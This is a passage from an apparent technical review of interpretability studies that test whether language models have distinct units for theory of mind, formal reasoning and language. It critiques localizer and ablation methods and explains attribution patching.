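Answering a false-belief question may mostly require entity tracking. A model has to record where the object was, who was there when it moved, and which location goes with the character in the question. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes such a mechanism in Llama-3-70B-Instruct and two other models. While reading, the model links each character to an object and its state. When a question names a character and an object, the model uses that link to look back and retrieve the right state. A model could track names and containers this way without any mechanism specific to minds.

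Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, tested this idea by comparing three kinds of problem, each of which asks about something that may be out of date. In the first, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and after she leaves, its owner drives it to Juniper Lane. In the second, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves. The third is a few lines of Python code. In Python, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of a list, which keeps its old values when the original changes, while `b = a` gives the same list a second name, so the change shows up under both names.

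For each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the researchers took the head's output at the last token of one prompt, put it into the model's run on another prompt, and measured how much the model's answer changed. Heads in roughly layers 29 to 35 responded to whether the belief, photograph or copy was out of date, and heads in later layers retrieved the answer. The pattern of effects across heads was similar for all three kinds of problem, correlating at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and 0.87 between beliefs and code.

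They then extracted the "out of date" signal from one kind of problem and added it to another. On belief problems, the signal from photographs was 111% as effective as the signal from beliefs, and the signal from code was 75% as effective. The signals transferred less well to photograph and code problems. On photograph problems, the belief signal had 68% of the effect of the photograph signal, and the code signal had 23%. On code problems, the belief and photograph signals each had less than 40% of the effect of the code signal. So the three kinds of problem share only part of their mechanism.

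If these results are right, the false-photograph control would cancel out the heads that contribute most to answering false-belief questions in language models, because those heads play the same role in questions about photographs. The localizer would then select units that respond to other differences between the stories, such as the presence of people, and the top-1% rule would always select enough of them to look like a network. The same subtraction reveals a region in the brain because people seem to have some additional processing specific to minds. The mixed results in models could mean that they have little or no such processing.

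Sahin and colleagues point out that failing to find heads specific to beliefs doesn't show that there are none. They tested two models on three simple storylines, all about first-order beliefs, which are beliefs about the world rather than about other people's beliefs. They also looked only at attention heads, so MLP neurons could still respond differently to beliefs and photographs.

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found part of the mechanism that separates beliefs from facts. Given "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", a model has to answer "blue" about Anna and "red" about the cup. The researchers searched for small sets of directions whose contents they could copy from one prompt to another to change the answer. One set carried the color for both kinds of question. Directions found by changing answers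 about Anna's belief were 87% to 95% as effective at changing answers about reality. Other directions, at the last token of the question, determined whether the model answered from the belief or from reality. When the researchers removed the belief directions from OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

This is close to the selective loss that the localizer studies tested for. But a companion study, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele and Wen, 2026), reports that models use the same kind of mechanism for paintings, memories and hypothetical situations. The mechanism seems to distinguish what is real from what is real only according to someone or something, and belief is one case of the latter.

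A localizer could overlook the mechanism because Steele and colleagues found it in combinations of units at one token, while AlKhamissi and colleagues tested single units averaged over a whole prompt. A unit can also distinguish beliefs from facts without determining the model's answer. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a simple classifier perfectly distinguished color words in the clause about Anna's belief from those in the clause about reality, but the directions that carried the color didn't control which clause's color the model reported.

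Earlier work had decoded beliefs from combinations of units. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Zhu and colleagues trained classifiers on attention heads in Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The classifiers decoded the character's belief and the true state of the world separately, and shifting the activations along the classifiers' learned directions changed the models' performance on theory-of-mind tasks. Most of this research is about false beliefs. *CoSToM* (2026) also looks for desires and intentions, by transferring a model's activations for a dialogue into a second copy of the model and asking that copy what a speaker believes, wants or intends.

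### Sparse parameters that affect false-belief questions

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for ToM in a model's weights instead of its units. They estimated how much a small change to each weight would affect errors on ToM questions, excluded the weights that also mattered for ordinary text, and replaced the most sensitive of the rest with an average value. Changing as little as 0.001% of the weights reduced performance. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy on questions about a character who misjudges what is in a bag fell from 66% to 32%, while random changes had no such effect. Neuroscience News' *AI Models Form Theory-of-Mind Beliefs* presented the finding as evidence that models use "a small, specialized subset of parameters" for ToM.

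The study's other tests don't support that description. Llama-3-8B's score also fell from 94.5% to 81.5% on questions about a character who had been told what was really in the bag. Most models did worse on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, and the models got worse at copying a sequence of tokens, which doesn't involve reasoning about minds. Wu and colleagues traced the effect to how most current models encode the position of each token. Jamba, a model without this encoding, did slightly better on ToM questions after the same treatment. The sensitive weights therefore seem to help models find information in a text, which is essential for tracking who saw what and for many other tasks.

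Wu and colleagues probably overestimate the damage, because they tried damaging different numbers of weights in each model and reported the number that reduced ToM performance most. Answer bias also reappears in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where accuracy on questions about the mistaken character rose from 18.5% to 54.5% while accuracy on questions about the informed one fell from 77% to 40%. Average accuracy over all eight kinds of question hardly changed, but anyone who looked only at false beliefs would have concluded that the damage had improved the model's theory of mind.

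### A test that could tell them apart

Questions about desires can help separate mind-reading from tracking outdated information. In one of Tsvilodub and colleagues' stories, a coach books an outdoor field and tells the team that they will go indoors only if there is lightning, but the storm never comes. To say where the coach wanted to practice, a model has to infer a wish, but nothing in the story is out of date. If a set of units serves mind-reading, ablating it should harm performance on questions about wishes and beliefs, but not on questions about photographs and copied lists. If the units track outdated information, ablating them should harm performance on questions about beliefs, photographs and copied lists, but not wishes.

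None of these studies made that comparison after ablation. The minimum-statistic version of LatentBeliefs comes closest at the selection stage, because it is meant to keep only units that respond more to both beliefs and desires than to every control, including photographs. Ablating those units harmed performance on ToM tasks only slightly more than ablating control units, and the interval for the difference starts at zero. Han and colleagues looked for social-reasoning neurons by their effect on a model's answers, a method that doesn't use the photograph control.

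The test would also need a model that is good at the task. Sclar and colleagues (2025) generated stories meant to be hard for models by varying who enters, leaves, speaks and moves things. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the 20 models in Tsvilodub and colleagues' ablations, got none of the hardest ones right. Models have improved a great deal since its release in 2024, but most localizer studies still use open models of about that age or older. If those models answer simple stories with shortcuts that fail on harder ones, a localizer applied to them may find the units that implement the shortcuts, and a more capable model could be organized differently.

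## Whether the selected units are the ones the model depends on

A localizer identifies units that respond differently to two conditions, but testing whether the model depends on those units requires altering them. A unit may respond strongly to stories about beliefs without contributing to the model's answer, and a unit that responds equally to all stories may still be essential.

### Responding to a condition and being needed for a task

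Suppose a network has only two units. It takes as input a story in which an object moves, along with either a person's belief about the object's location or a photograph of it. It classifies the belief or photograph as showing the old location or the new one. Unit A is 1 if the story is about a person and 0 if it is about a photograph. Unit B is 1 if the belief or photograph is out of date and −1 if it is up to date. The network calculates a score, 0 × A + 2 × B, and answers "old" if the score is positive and "new" if it is negative.

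| Story | Unit A | Unit B | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, out of date | 1 | 1 | 2 | Old |
| Belief, up to date | 1 | −1 | −2 | New |
| Photograph, out of date | 0 | 1 | 2 | Old |
| Photograph, up to date | 0 | −1 | −2 | New |

A localizer that compared the belief stories with the photograph stories would select unit A, which separates them perfectly. Unit B would get a t-value of zero because its average is the same in both conditions. But zeroing A doesn't change the scores, since the network multiplies it by 0, while zeroing B makes every score 0, so the network performs at chance.

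Both kinds of unit have likely counterparts in real models. The attention heads that Sahin and colleagues found resemble unit B, because they signal that something is out of date, whether a belief or a photograph. Han and colleagues point out that many neurons may respond differently to "key" and "keys" without affecting whether the model continues with "is" or "are", which would make them like unit A.

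Ablation can mislead too. If the network had two copies of unit B and added their outputs, zeroing one copy would halve the score but leave every answer correct. A researcher who removed only that copy would wrongly conclude that the network didn't depend on the signal.

Researchers have argued since at least 2018 about whether image-recognition networks depend on their selective units. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes experiments by Morcos and colleagues, who removed units and measured how much accuracy fell. Units that responded mainly to one class of image were no more important than units with no clear preference. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. Removing a unit selective for beds greatly damaged the recognition of bed-related images, but such damage would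 barely change the average over all classes. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, losing one class completely lowers overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

The reply shows that selective units can matter, but not that they are necessary. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that Leavitt and Morcos penalized networks for class selectivity during training and found that selectivity was unnecessary and, in some cases, made the networks worse.

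Recent results from language models are just as mixed. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined sparse features in GPT-2 that each respond to a particular name when that person is receiving something. Removing one feature weakened the model's preference for the right name when that name was the answer, and had almost no effect otherwise. But the model's accuracy hardly depends on these features, since removing the five most selective ones together lowered it only from 100% to 98.4%.

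*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) looked for neurons selective for the parts that words play in an event, such as who acted and when. Zeroing the neurons selective for time lowered scores on that role in models of every size, by 2.4% to 4.9%. Zeroing the neurons selective for location or manner had almost no effect. In the two larger models, zeroing those selective for the person acting raised scores on that role, by 1.9% and 14.4%. But the researchers trained the models further after zeroing the neurons, which may have repaired some of the damage before they measured it.

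### Top, bottom and random units

Jamaa and colleagues tested directly whether the MD and ToM localizers select units that the models depend on. They studied 11 language models and five vision-language models, with 3 to 90 billion parameters, using the same localizers as AlKhamissi and colleagues. In each model they zeroed the 1% of units with the highest t-values ("top"), the 1% with the lowest ("bottom") and a random 1%, drawn 15 times. They then tested the models on six sets of multiple-choice questions.

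| Benchmark | Material | Questions | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Short stories about an object that moves | 231 | 11 language |
| OpenToM | Longer stories whose characters have personalities and intentions | 686 | 11 language |
| FanToM | Conversations that people join and leave | 642 | 11 language |
| MATH | Mathematics problems in text | 4,914 | 11 language |
| MathVista | Mathematics problems with images | 540 | 5 vision-language |
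| MMStar | Questions about images, including perception, logic, science and mathematics | 1,500 | 5 vision-language |

Ablating the top units did not lower accuracy significantly more than ablating the bottom or random units on any benchmark. On MATH, ablating the bottom units lowered accuracy significantly more than ablating the top or random units. On all three ToM benchmarks, accuracy fell further when Jamaa and colleagues ablated the MD localizer's top units than when they ablated the ToM localizer's.

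They conclude that the results cast doubt on whether contrast localizers find causally relevant units. For the MD localizer, they recommend richer materials, such as multiplication, logic puzzles and memory tasks. For ToM, they suggest adding a contrast from brain research that compares 48 stories about people in physical or emotional pain with versions that leave the pain out. Researchers could then keep only the units that pass both contrasts.

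The lack of a significant difference is weaker evidence for the image benchmarks than for the others. Jamaa and colleagues used paired t-tests, with each model supplying one pair of scores. To be significant at the 5% level, the average difference has to exceed about 1.24 standard deviations of the differences with five models, compared with 0.67 with 11 models. MMStar is also a poor test of an MD network in particular, since many of its questions are about what is in a picture.

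Tests across models can also miss an effect that exists in only one of them. AlKhamissi and colleagues based their case for MD units mainly on Phi-3.5-Mini, which is one of the 11 language models that Jamaa and colleagues tested. A large effect in Phi alone would not make the average difference significant, so the newer study doesn't rule out an MD network in that model. But it is evidence against the idea that the localizers find such networks in language models generally.

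The scoring introduces other uncertainties. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers, whereas Jamaa and colleagues had the model generate the letter of the correct answer. A damaged model might still assign the correct answer the highest probability but no longer produce a letter. On ToMi, Jamaa and colleagues used only the false-belief questions, so a change in the model's bias towards the object's original location could be mistaken for a change in its ability to reason about beliefs.

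### What the bottom units are

Jamaa and colleagues ranked units by t-value, and the lowest t-values are strongly negative. A unit at the bottom of the MD ranking responds more to easy sums than to hard ones, and a unit at the bottom of the ToM ranking responds more to photograph stories than to belief stories. These units are as selective as the top ones, in the opposite direction. Yet the paper describes them as the least activated and least involved in the task, and calls it unexpected that removing them does harm. The uninvolved units, if a t-value can identify them at all, would be in the middle of the ranking.

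The two kinds of control use units with very different t-values. If none of LLaMA-3.1-8B's 131,072 units really distinguished the two conditions, the bottom 1% would still all have t-values below about −2.3 from noise alone. The 1% nearest zero would all be between about −0.013 and 0.013. In a real model, many units do distinguish the conditions, so the bottom 1% would be even further from zero.

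Computing the t-values from signed activations, as in the formula that Jamaa and colleagues give, would create a deeper problem. Whether a unit counted as top or bottom would depend partly on how training happened to set the signs. A unit that averages −3 on hard sums and −1 on easy ones gets a negative t-value, even though it is further from zero on the hard sums. In a LLaMA model, one can also reverse the sign of a position in the residual stream, along with the weights that write to it and read from it, without changing the model's output. A unit with a t-value of 8 would then have a t-value of −8 and move from the top set to the bottom set. Using magnitudes, as AlKhamissi and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but the bottom units would still be ones that respond more strongly to the control condition.

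This makes the MATH result less strange. Easy sums also require arithmetic, so units that prefer them may well contribute to it. The bottom set may also include residual positions with very large positive values at the first token. In a model that splits numbers into digits, the hard prompts are longer, so such a position would have a lower average on them and could end up at the bottom of the ranking. Zeroing it could damage the model's performance on any task. Researchers could test this possible explanation by checking the size of the bottom units' activations.

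Reinterpreting the bottom units doesn't vindicate the localizers, though. Removing the top units didn't hurt performance significantly more than removing random ones, and neither this comparison nor the one between the MD and ToM localizers involves the bottom units. Even the MATH result still counts against the localizers, because an MD network is supposed to respond more to hard problems, so removing the units that did so should have hurt more than removing the units that responded more to easy ones.

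At least two things could explain why MD units mattered more than ToM units for ToM tasks. The two localizers may fail to separate different abilities, as Jamaa and colleagues suggest. Or the ToM localizer, with only 10 stories per condition, may select its top 1% of units almost at random, while the MD localizer, with 100 items per condition, selects units that are important for many tasks. The ToM localizer has failed in both cases, but adding more stories of the same kind could fix only the second problem.

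Tsvilodub and colleagues avoided the sign problem by choosing control units with t-values close to zero. They call these the "least active" units, but a t-value near zero doesn't mean that a unit is inactive. A unit with a value of 5 in both conditions has a t-value of zero, and so does unit B in the small network. Each kind of control answers a different question:

| Control units | What the comparison tests |
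|---|---|
| Lowest t-values | Whether preferring the target condition matters more than preferring the control condition |
| t-values near zero | Whether selective units matter more than unselective ones |
| Random | Whether the selected units matter more than typical units |
| Random, but with similar activation sizes and in the same layers | Whether the selected units matter more than units that would be about as disruptive to remove |

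The last comparison is the most useful for deciding whether a localizer has found something specific, but none of the MD or ToM localizer studies included it.

### What a convincing ablation study needs

The most persuasive evidence would be a double dissociation. Suppose that removing a model's ToM units lowers its score by 15 points on questions about beliefs and by 3 points on hard sums. Any damage to the model may affect questions about beliefs more. But if removing the MD units lowers the score by 3 points on beliefs and 15 on hard sums, that can't explain both results. This test is more practical for ToM and MD units than for language units, since a model could lose its ToM or MD units and still understand the questions.

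Each ability also needs more than one test. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of attention heads whose removal would produce a chosen kind of impaired answer, using either a Cinderella task or a task about a sandwich. The sets found with the two tasks shared heads, but a set found with one task rarely produced the same impairment on the other, where the median probability of the intended answer was 0.002. Localizers have an advantage because researchers select the units with one set of materials and test them with another. But a drop in performance on ToMi alone might be specific to stories about objects in containers.

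The intact model also has to be good at the task, because ablation can't lower a score that is already at chance. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested each model only on datasets where it scored above chance. Han and colleagues required more. They built pairs of slightly different problems with different answers, and used a task only if the model solved both problems in at least 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 25%. AlKhamissi and colleagues set no minimum, and several of their models scored at chance on MATH or ToMi before any ablation.

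Control units should match the selected ones in how disruptive they would be to remove, which depends partly on their location. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that removing random parts of the first layer of a model called OLMoE reduced its accuracy at continuing sequences by 43 percentage points. A large loss after removing selected parts of that layer would therefore be weak evidence about what those parts do. AlKhamissi and colleagues drew their random units from the whole model, although their MD units were clustered in particular layers.

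Activation size matters for the same reason. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tried to eliminate very large activations by giving small models a separate, protected channel for their answers, but the models produced the large values again inside that channel. Researchers should therefore expect such values in most models and account for them when designing controls. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) shows how to do this. To test 26 sparse features, the researchers drew three random sets of 26 other features that were active about as often and as strongly, then reran the same prompts with the same random seeds.

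With only three random sets, even if the selected units were no different from random ones, removing them would still do more harm than removing any of the random sets one time in four. With 15 sets the chance is one in 16, and with 19 it is one in 20. Pooling several models helps, but not for a claim that some models have a network and others don't, which has to be tested in each model separately. Random sets can also differ a good deal from one another. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five random attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 6.0% on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8.

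Using only a few random draws is especially risky when a model has rare but important units. Suppose a model has five units it can't do without. A random 1% of its units has about a 5% chance of including any of them. Three draws would miss all five about 86% of the time, and 15 draws about 47% of the time. If the localizer happened to select one of the five and the random draws missed them all, the damage would look specific to the task.

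Finally, researchers should try more than one replacement value for the selected units. They can use zero, the unit's own average, or the value the unit would have on a matched problem with a different answer. The last is realistic but gives the model misleading information. Han and colleagues compared all three in Qwen2.5-32B. Replacing the values of neurons important for one formal-reasoning task lowered accuracy on other such tasks by 32.9 points with values from matched problems, 8.0 with averages and 6.2 with zeros. Accuracy losses from different replacement methods are therefore not comparable, although all three methods harmed related tasks more than unrelated ones.

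Replacing part of a model with zeros sometimes has nearly the same effect as replacing it with averages. When *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization* removed the five heads most important for school mathematics, the score fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages. But an average is an independent check only if it differs from zero, and in Kryvosheieva and colleagues' study of grammar it rarely did. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) replaced weights in a small Gemma model with zero or with several kinds of average. The average over a whole matrix of weights had almost the same effect as zero, while averages over single rows or columns changed the model's writing in more varied ways.

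### How the localizer studies compare

| Study | Double dissociation | Intact scores above chance | Control units matched on | Random draws | Replacement value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues, language | Not tested | Yes, for grammar | Number | 3 | Zero |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues, MD and ToM | Not tested | Not in every model | Number | 3 | Zero |
| Jamaa and colleagues | MD units did more harm to ToM tasks than ToM units did | No minimum set | Number | 15 | Zero |
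| Tsvilodub and colleagues | ToM units tested on other abilities, but not the reverse | Yes | Number, with t-values near zero | None | Zero |

Poorly matched controls can make ordinary damage look like the loss of a specialized network, which casts doubt on the positive results, such as Mistral's for ToM and Phi's for MD. Some of the negative results are also doubtful, because a network that exists can go undetected if the model is guessing or the localizer has too few stories. Tsvilodub and colleagues found a small average effect, but their control units may be less important than typical units, and without random draws there is no way to tell.

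The language result is less vulnerable to this criticism than the others because the effect is so large. Averaged over the ten models, ablating the top 1% of language units lowered scores by about 12 times as many points as ablating random ones, and the ratio was above three in every model. Three unlucky draws of random units are therefore very unlikely to explain the difference, though a few outlier units still could.

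Some of the gaps would take little extra work to fill. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected both MD and ToM units in the same ten models and had both the MATH and ToMi benchmarks, but they report only the effect of MD units on MATH and of ToM units on ToMi. Testing each set on the other benchmark would take 20 more runs, two per model, and would show whether Mistral's ToM units matter less for mathematics than its MD units do. More random draws of units, matched for layer and activation size, would need no new stories or arithmetic problems.

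## Finding units by their effect on the answer

Researchers can rank units by how much they affect the answer, instead of first looking for units that prefer one kind of material and then testing whether they matter. The most direct way is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on one problem, gives a single unit the value it has on a slightly different problem, and measures how far the answer shifts. But this takes a separate run for every unit, and Mistral-Small-24B has 1.3 million MLP neurons. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once. According to *AtP* (2024), it needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation also used in training to find how each internal value affects the output.

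With this method, Han and colleagues found the best evidence so far that language models use largely separate neurons for language and for different kinds of reasoning.

### How attribution patching works

The method uses pairs of problems that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Suppose for simplicity that the model writes each answer, 101 or 102, as one token. Before it calculates probabilities, a model gives every token a raw score called a logit. Let L be the logit of 101 minus the logit of 102, so that L is high when the model favors 101. The researchers record each neuron's value on both problems at the last token before the answer. They also calculate the gradient of L for each neuron, which is how fast L changes as the neuron's value changes. The neuron's score is

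attribution = (value on 86 + 15 − value on 86 + 16) × gradient of L

Suppose a neuron has a value of 3.0 on 86 + 15 and 1.0 on 86 + 16, and the gradient in the second run is 0.2. Its score is (3.0 − 1.0) × 0.2 = 0.4, so putting the value 3.0 into the run on 86 + 16 should raise L by about 0.4 and push the model towards 101. This table compares it with three other invented neurons.

| Neuron | Value on 86 + 15 | Value on 86 + 16 | Gradient | Score |
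|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the last digit of the sum | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Responds to any digit | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Responds to 15, but later steps ignore it | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pushes towards the wrong sum | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The neuron that responds to any digit could easily pass the MD localizer, but it scores zero here because both problems have the same number of digits. The two methods also give different results for the two-unit network from the discussion of ablation, where a localizer would select unit A and miss unit B. If a person's belief changes from up to date to out of date, B goes from −1 to 1 and its gradient is 2, so it scores 4. A has the same value in both cases, so it scores zero.

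A localizer therefore finds units that respond more to one kind of material, while attribution patching finds units that carry the information that decides between two answers. Attribution patching can also miss units that the model needs. A neuron that stored the 86 would be essential to both sums, but it would score zero because its value would be the same in both.

### How accurate the estimate is

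Attribution patching assumes the gradient is constant between the two values. Suppose the gradient of the first neuron in the table falls steadily from 0.2 to zero as its value rises from 1.0 to 3.0. The true effect would then be 0.2, half the estimate.

Errors this large do occur. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the source of the method Han and colleagues used, compared estimated and exact effects for the connections between parts of a model. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and tended to be about twice as large. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) made the same comparison in models that control robots, and in one of them the correlation was only 0.09.

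Some of the error is easy to find or correct. In GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traced 80% of the error to four components, which researchers could measure exactly. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) found that most of the error comes from the simplest kind of curvature, which one extra calculation can estimate.

Han and colleagues used the uncorrected estimates only to choose which neurons to ablate. A wrongly chosen neuron would mostly weaken their results. Missed neurons are a bigger concern, because if the estimates were worse for one kind of task, that task's neurons would look less important than they are.

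### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues assembled 46 tasks and assigned each to the brain's language network, its MD network, its ToM network, or a fourth network that responds when people reason about the physical world.

| Domain | Tasks | Example of a pair | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "The actresses" / "The actress" | stand / stands |
| Formal reasoning (MD network) | 20: 9 arithmetic, 4 logic, 7 code and algorithms | 132 − 129 / 130 − 129 | 3 / 1 |
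| Physical reasoning | 9 | A hollow rubber duck / a heavy iron chain dropped into water | floats / sinks |
| Social reasoning (ToM network) | 9 | Ali goes to the gym / the library every day | wants to exercise / to study |

Their six models came from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. For each task, they added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs and kept the 0.1% of the model's MLP neurons with the highest positive totals, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per model.

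The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons selected for both divided by the number selected for at least one. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. With 1,311 neurons selected per task, these figures correspond to about 300 and 76 shared neurons. Two random sets of 1,311 neurons would share about one, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

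The researchers also gave the overlaps, without the domain labels, to a clustering algorithm set to form four groups. The adjusted Rand index between these groups and the four domains was 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is a chance match. Because the number of groups was fixed in advance, this result doesn't show that four is the natural number.

The ablations changed the values of neurons selected for one task while the model performed another. For example, a model might compute 86 + 15 while its neurons for subject-verb agreement were set to the values they have on 86 + 16. Over all 2,070 combinations of two different tasks, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when both tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were not. All six models showed this pattern, with average losses of 18.2 to 26.4 points within domains and 2.1 to 3.8 points across them.

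The domains differ a good deal. In this table, overlaps are percentages and losses are percentage points.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on its own tasks | Loss its neurons cause elsewhere | Loss other neurons cause to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
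| Social reasoning | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

For language, formal reasoning and physical reasoning, this is close to the double dissociation that the localizer studies lacked. The neurons from other domains are also good controls, because the researchers selected the same number of them in the same way.

The social result is much less certain. Ablating social neurons lowered scores by 7.9 points on other social tasks and 2.0 points on tasks in other domains, while ablating neurons from other domains lowered social scores by 3.7 points. The 7.9-point drop was not significantly larger than the other two (p = 0.074 and 0.146), although the difference in overlap was significant (p = 0.017). A model could still have a distinct set of social neurons, but these ablations don't establish that it does.

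The average loss of 25.9 points also depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and supplies 380 of the 580 combinations within a domain. Giving the four domains equal weight reduces the average to 19.1 points, and leaving out formal reasoning reduces it to 14.3. Both are still several times the loss across domains.

### How well the separation holds up

The small losses across domains may result from how the researchers replaced the neurons' values. The sums 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 have the same grammar, so a neuron for subject-verb agreement probably has nearly the same value on both. Replacing one value with the other would then change almost nothing, even if the model needed that neuron to read the sum.

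Setting a neuron to an average value or to zero removes its normal activity. In their supplement, Han and colleagues compare the three replacement methods in Qwen2.5-32B across all four domains. Each cell in the table gives the loss on tasks in the same domain, then the loss on tasks in other domains.

| Domain | Values from the paired problem | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
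| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

Zeroing the language neurons barely affected reasoning, so the choice of replacement values doesn't explain the separation between language and reasoning. But the losses within domains were much smaller when neurons were set to averages or zeros, especially for physical and social reasoning. Much of the damage in the main experiment therefore came from giving the model misleading information rather than from losing the neurons.

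The separation also weakens as the researchers select more neurons. At a cut-off of 5%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Ablating these neurons in Qwen2.5-32B lowered scores by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 across them, averaged over the four domains. The specialized neurons are therefore a small group at the top of the ranking, and most neurons below them are much less specific. The supplement used this 5% selection for its rubber-band example, in which the model answered a single question in free text, with bad grammar after one ablation and bad physics after another.

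Many tasks within a domain are very similar. Eight of the nine arithmetic tasks are variations of one another that use addition and subtraction or multiplication and division, two numbers or three, and digits or words. Five of the eight language tasks test agreement, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues had already found that different kinds of agreement share units. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples.

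The supplement has no analysis without the close relatives, but its figures weaken this objection for formal reasoning. Only about a third of the combinations of formal tasks pair tasks of the same type, such as arithmetic with arithmetic. If ablating neurons for one type didn't affect the other types, losses within types would have to average about 97 points to produce the overall average of 32.0. Some of the damage must therefore spread between arithmetic, logic and code.

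The social tasks have a different problem. Neurons that respond to whether an event is pleasant could affect many of the answers without representing anyone's mind, because six of the nine published examples depend on whether something is good or bad: joyful or sad, proud or ashamed, helping or coercing, moral or immoral. Only one task is about beliefs, and the belief in its example isn't mistaken. None of the tasks compares beliefs with outdated photographs, so the experiment couldn't detect the shared mechanism that Sahin and colleagues found.

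Han and colleagues tested whether the groups merely reflect what the prompts are about. They measured the similarity between the tasks' prompts in four ways and ran the same clustering on each measure.

| Basis for the clustering | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| Shared neurons | 0.78 |
| Sentence embeddings (SBERT) | 0.39 |
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.36 |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.12 |
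| Qwen2.5-32B's own input vectors | 0.04 |

None of the four measures of prompt similarity matched the domains as well as the neurons did. On every measure, two tasks in the same domain shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. This excess was 0.14 standard deviations after accounting for sentence embeddings, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other measures, so the overall meaning of the prompts may explain a fair amount of the pattern. The measures also don't account for similarity between answers. Arithmetic tasks, for example, all have numerical answers and may share neurons that favor particular digits.

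A comparison with the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) addresses the same worry. GPT-2 solved both problems in 77% of language pairs, but in only 3% of formal, 5% of physical and 9% of social pairs. Guessing would give 25%, and GPT-2 did worse on those three because it usually gave the same answer to both problems. Its neurons grouped by domain only weakly, and the grouping nearly disappeared without the language tasks. The tasks and the method therefore don't produce the four groups by themselves. However, GPT-2 is almost 200 times smaller than the smallest of the six models, and attribution patching has little to measure when a model responds to both problems in the same way. A model with a few billion parameters that could do some of the reasoning tasks but not others would be a more informative comparison.

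Han and colleagues matched the two problems in each pair for length, format and general complexity. This is good practice, but it means that a neuron that responded only to difficulty would have the same value on both problems and score zero. The supplement does not vary difficulty separately. The experiment therefore can't show that the formal-reasoning neurons are an MD network. They could instead be a collection of neurons for mathematics, logic and code.

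The pairs can also cancel out the reasoning. Three of the four logic tasks keep the premises the same but ask which conclusion is wrong instead of which is right. A neuron that represented the valid conclusion would have the same value either way, so the highest scores may go to neurons that combine the conclusion with the wording of the question.

**The match with the brain.** Han and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that many of the tasks have never been tested with brain recordings, and that they assigned these tasks to networks based on what is generally known about each network. The clusters therefore match the researchers' expectations about the brain, which may be wrong for particular tasks. Logic is a likely example, given Kean and colleagues' results for syllogisms. The same uncertainty affects Han and colleagues' inference from the match that modularity may be a general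 property of intelligent systems.

The results cover only tasks the models could solve. Qwen2.5-72B met the 60% minimum described earlier on all 46 tasks, OLMo-2-32B met it on 35, and all six models met it on 29. The models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, also had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Current models usually write out their reasoning on hard problems, and nobody has tested whether the same separation holds while they do.

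### Circuits for language and reasoning

Hanna and colleagues had used a related method on five smaller models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and found much less separation. They compared five language tasks with five "functional" tasks, such as tracking which object is in which box, naming a country's capital, or continuing "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year. They left out social reasoning because models were generally poor at it.

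For each task they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that can do the task almost alone. They gave everything outside the circuit its values from an altered prompt and measured

F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

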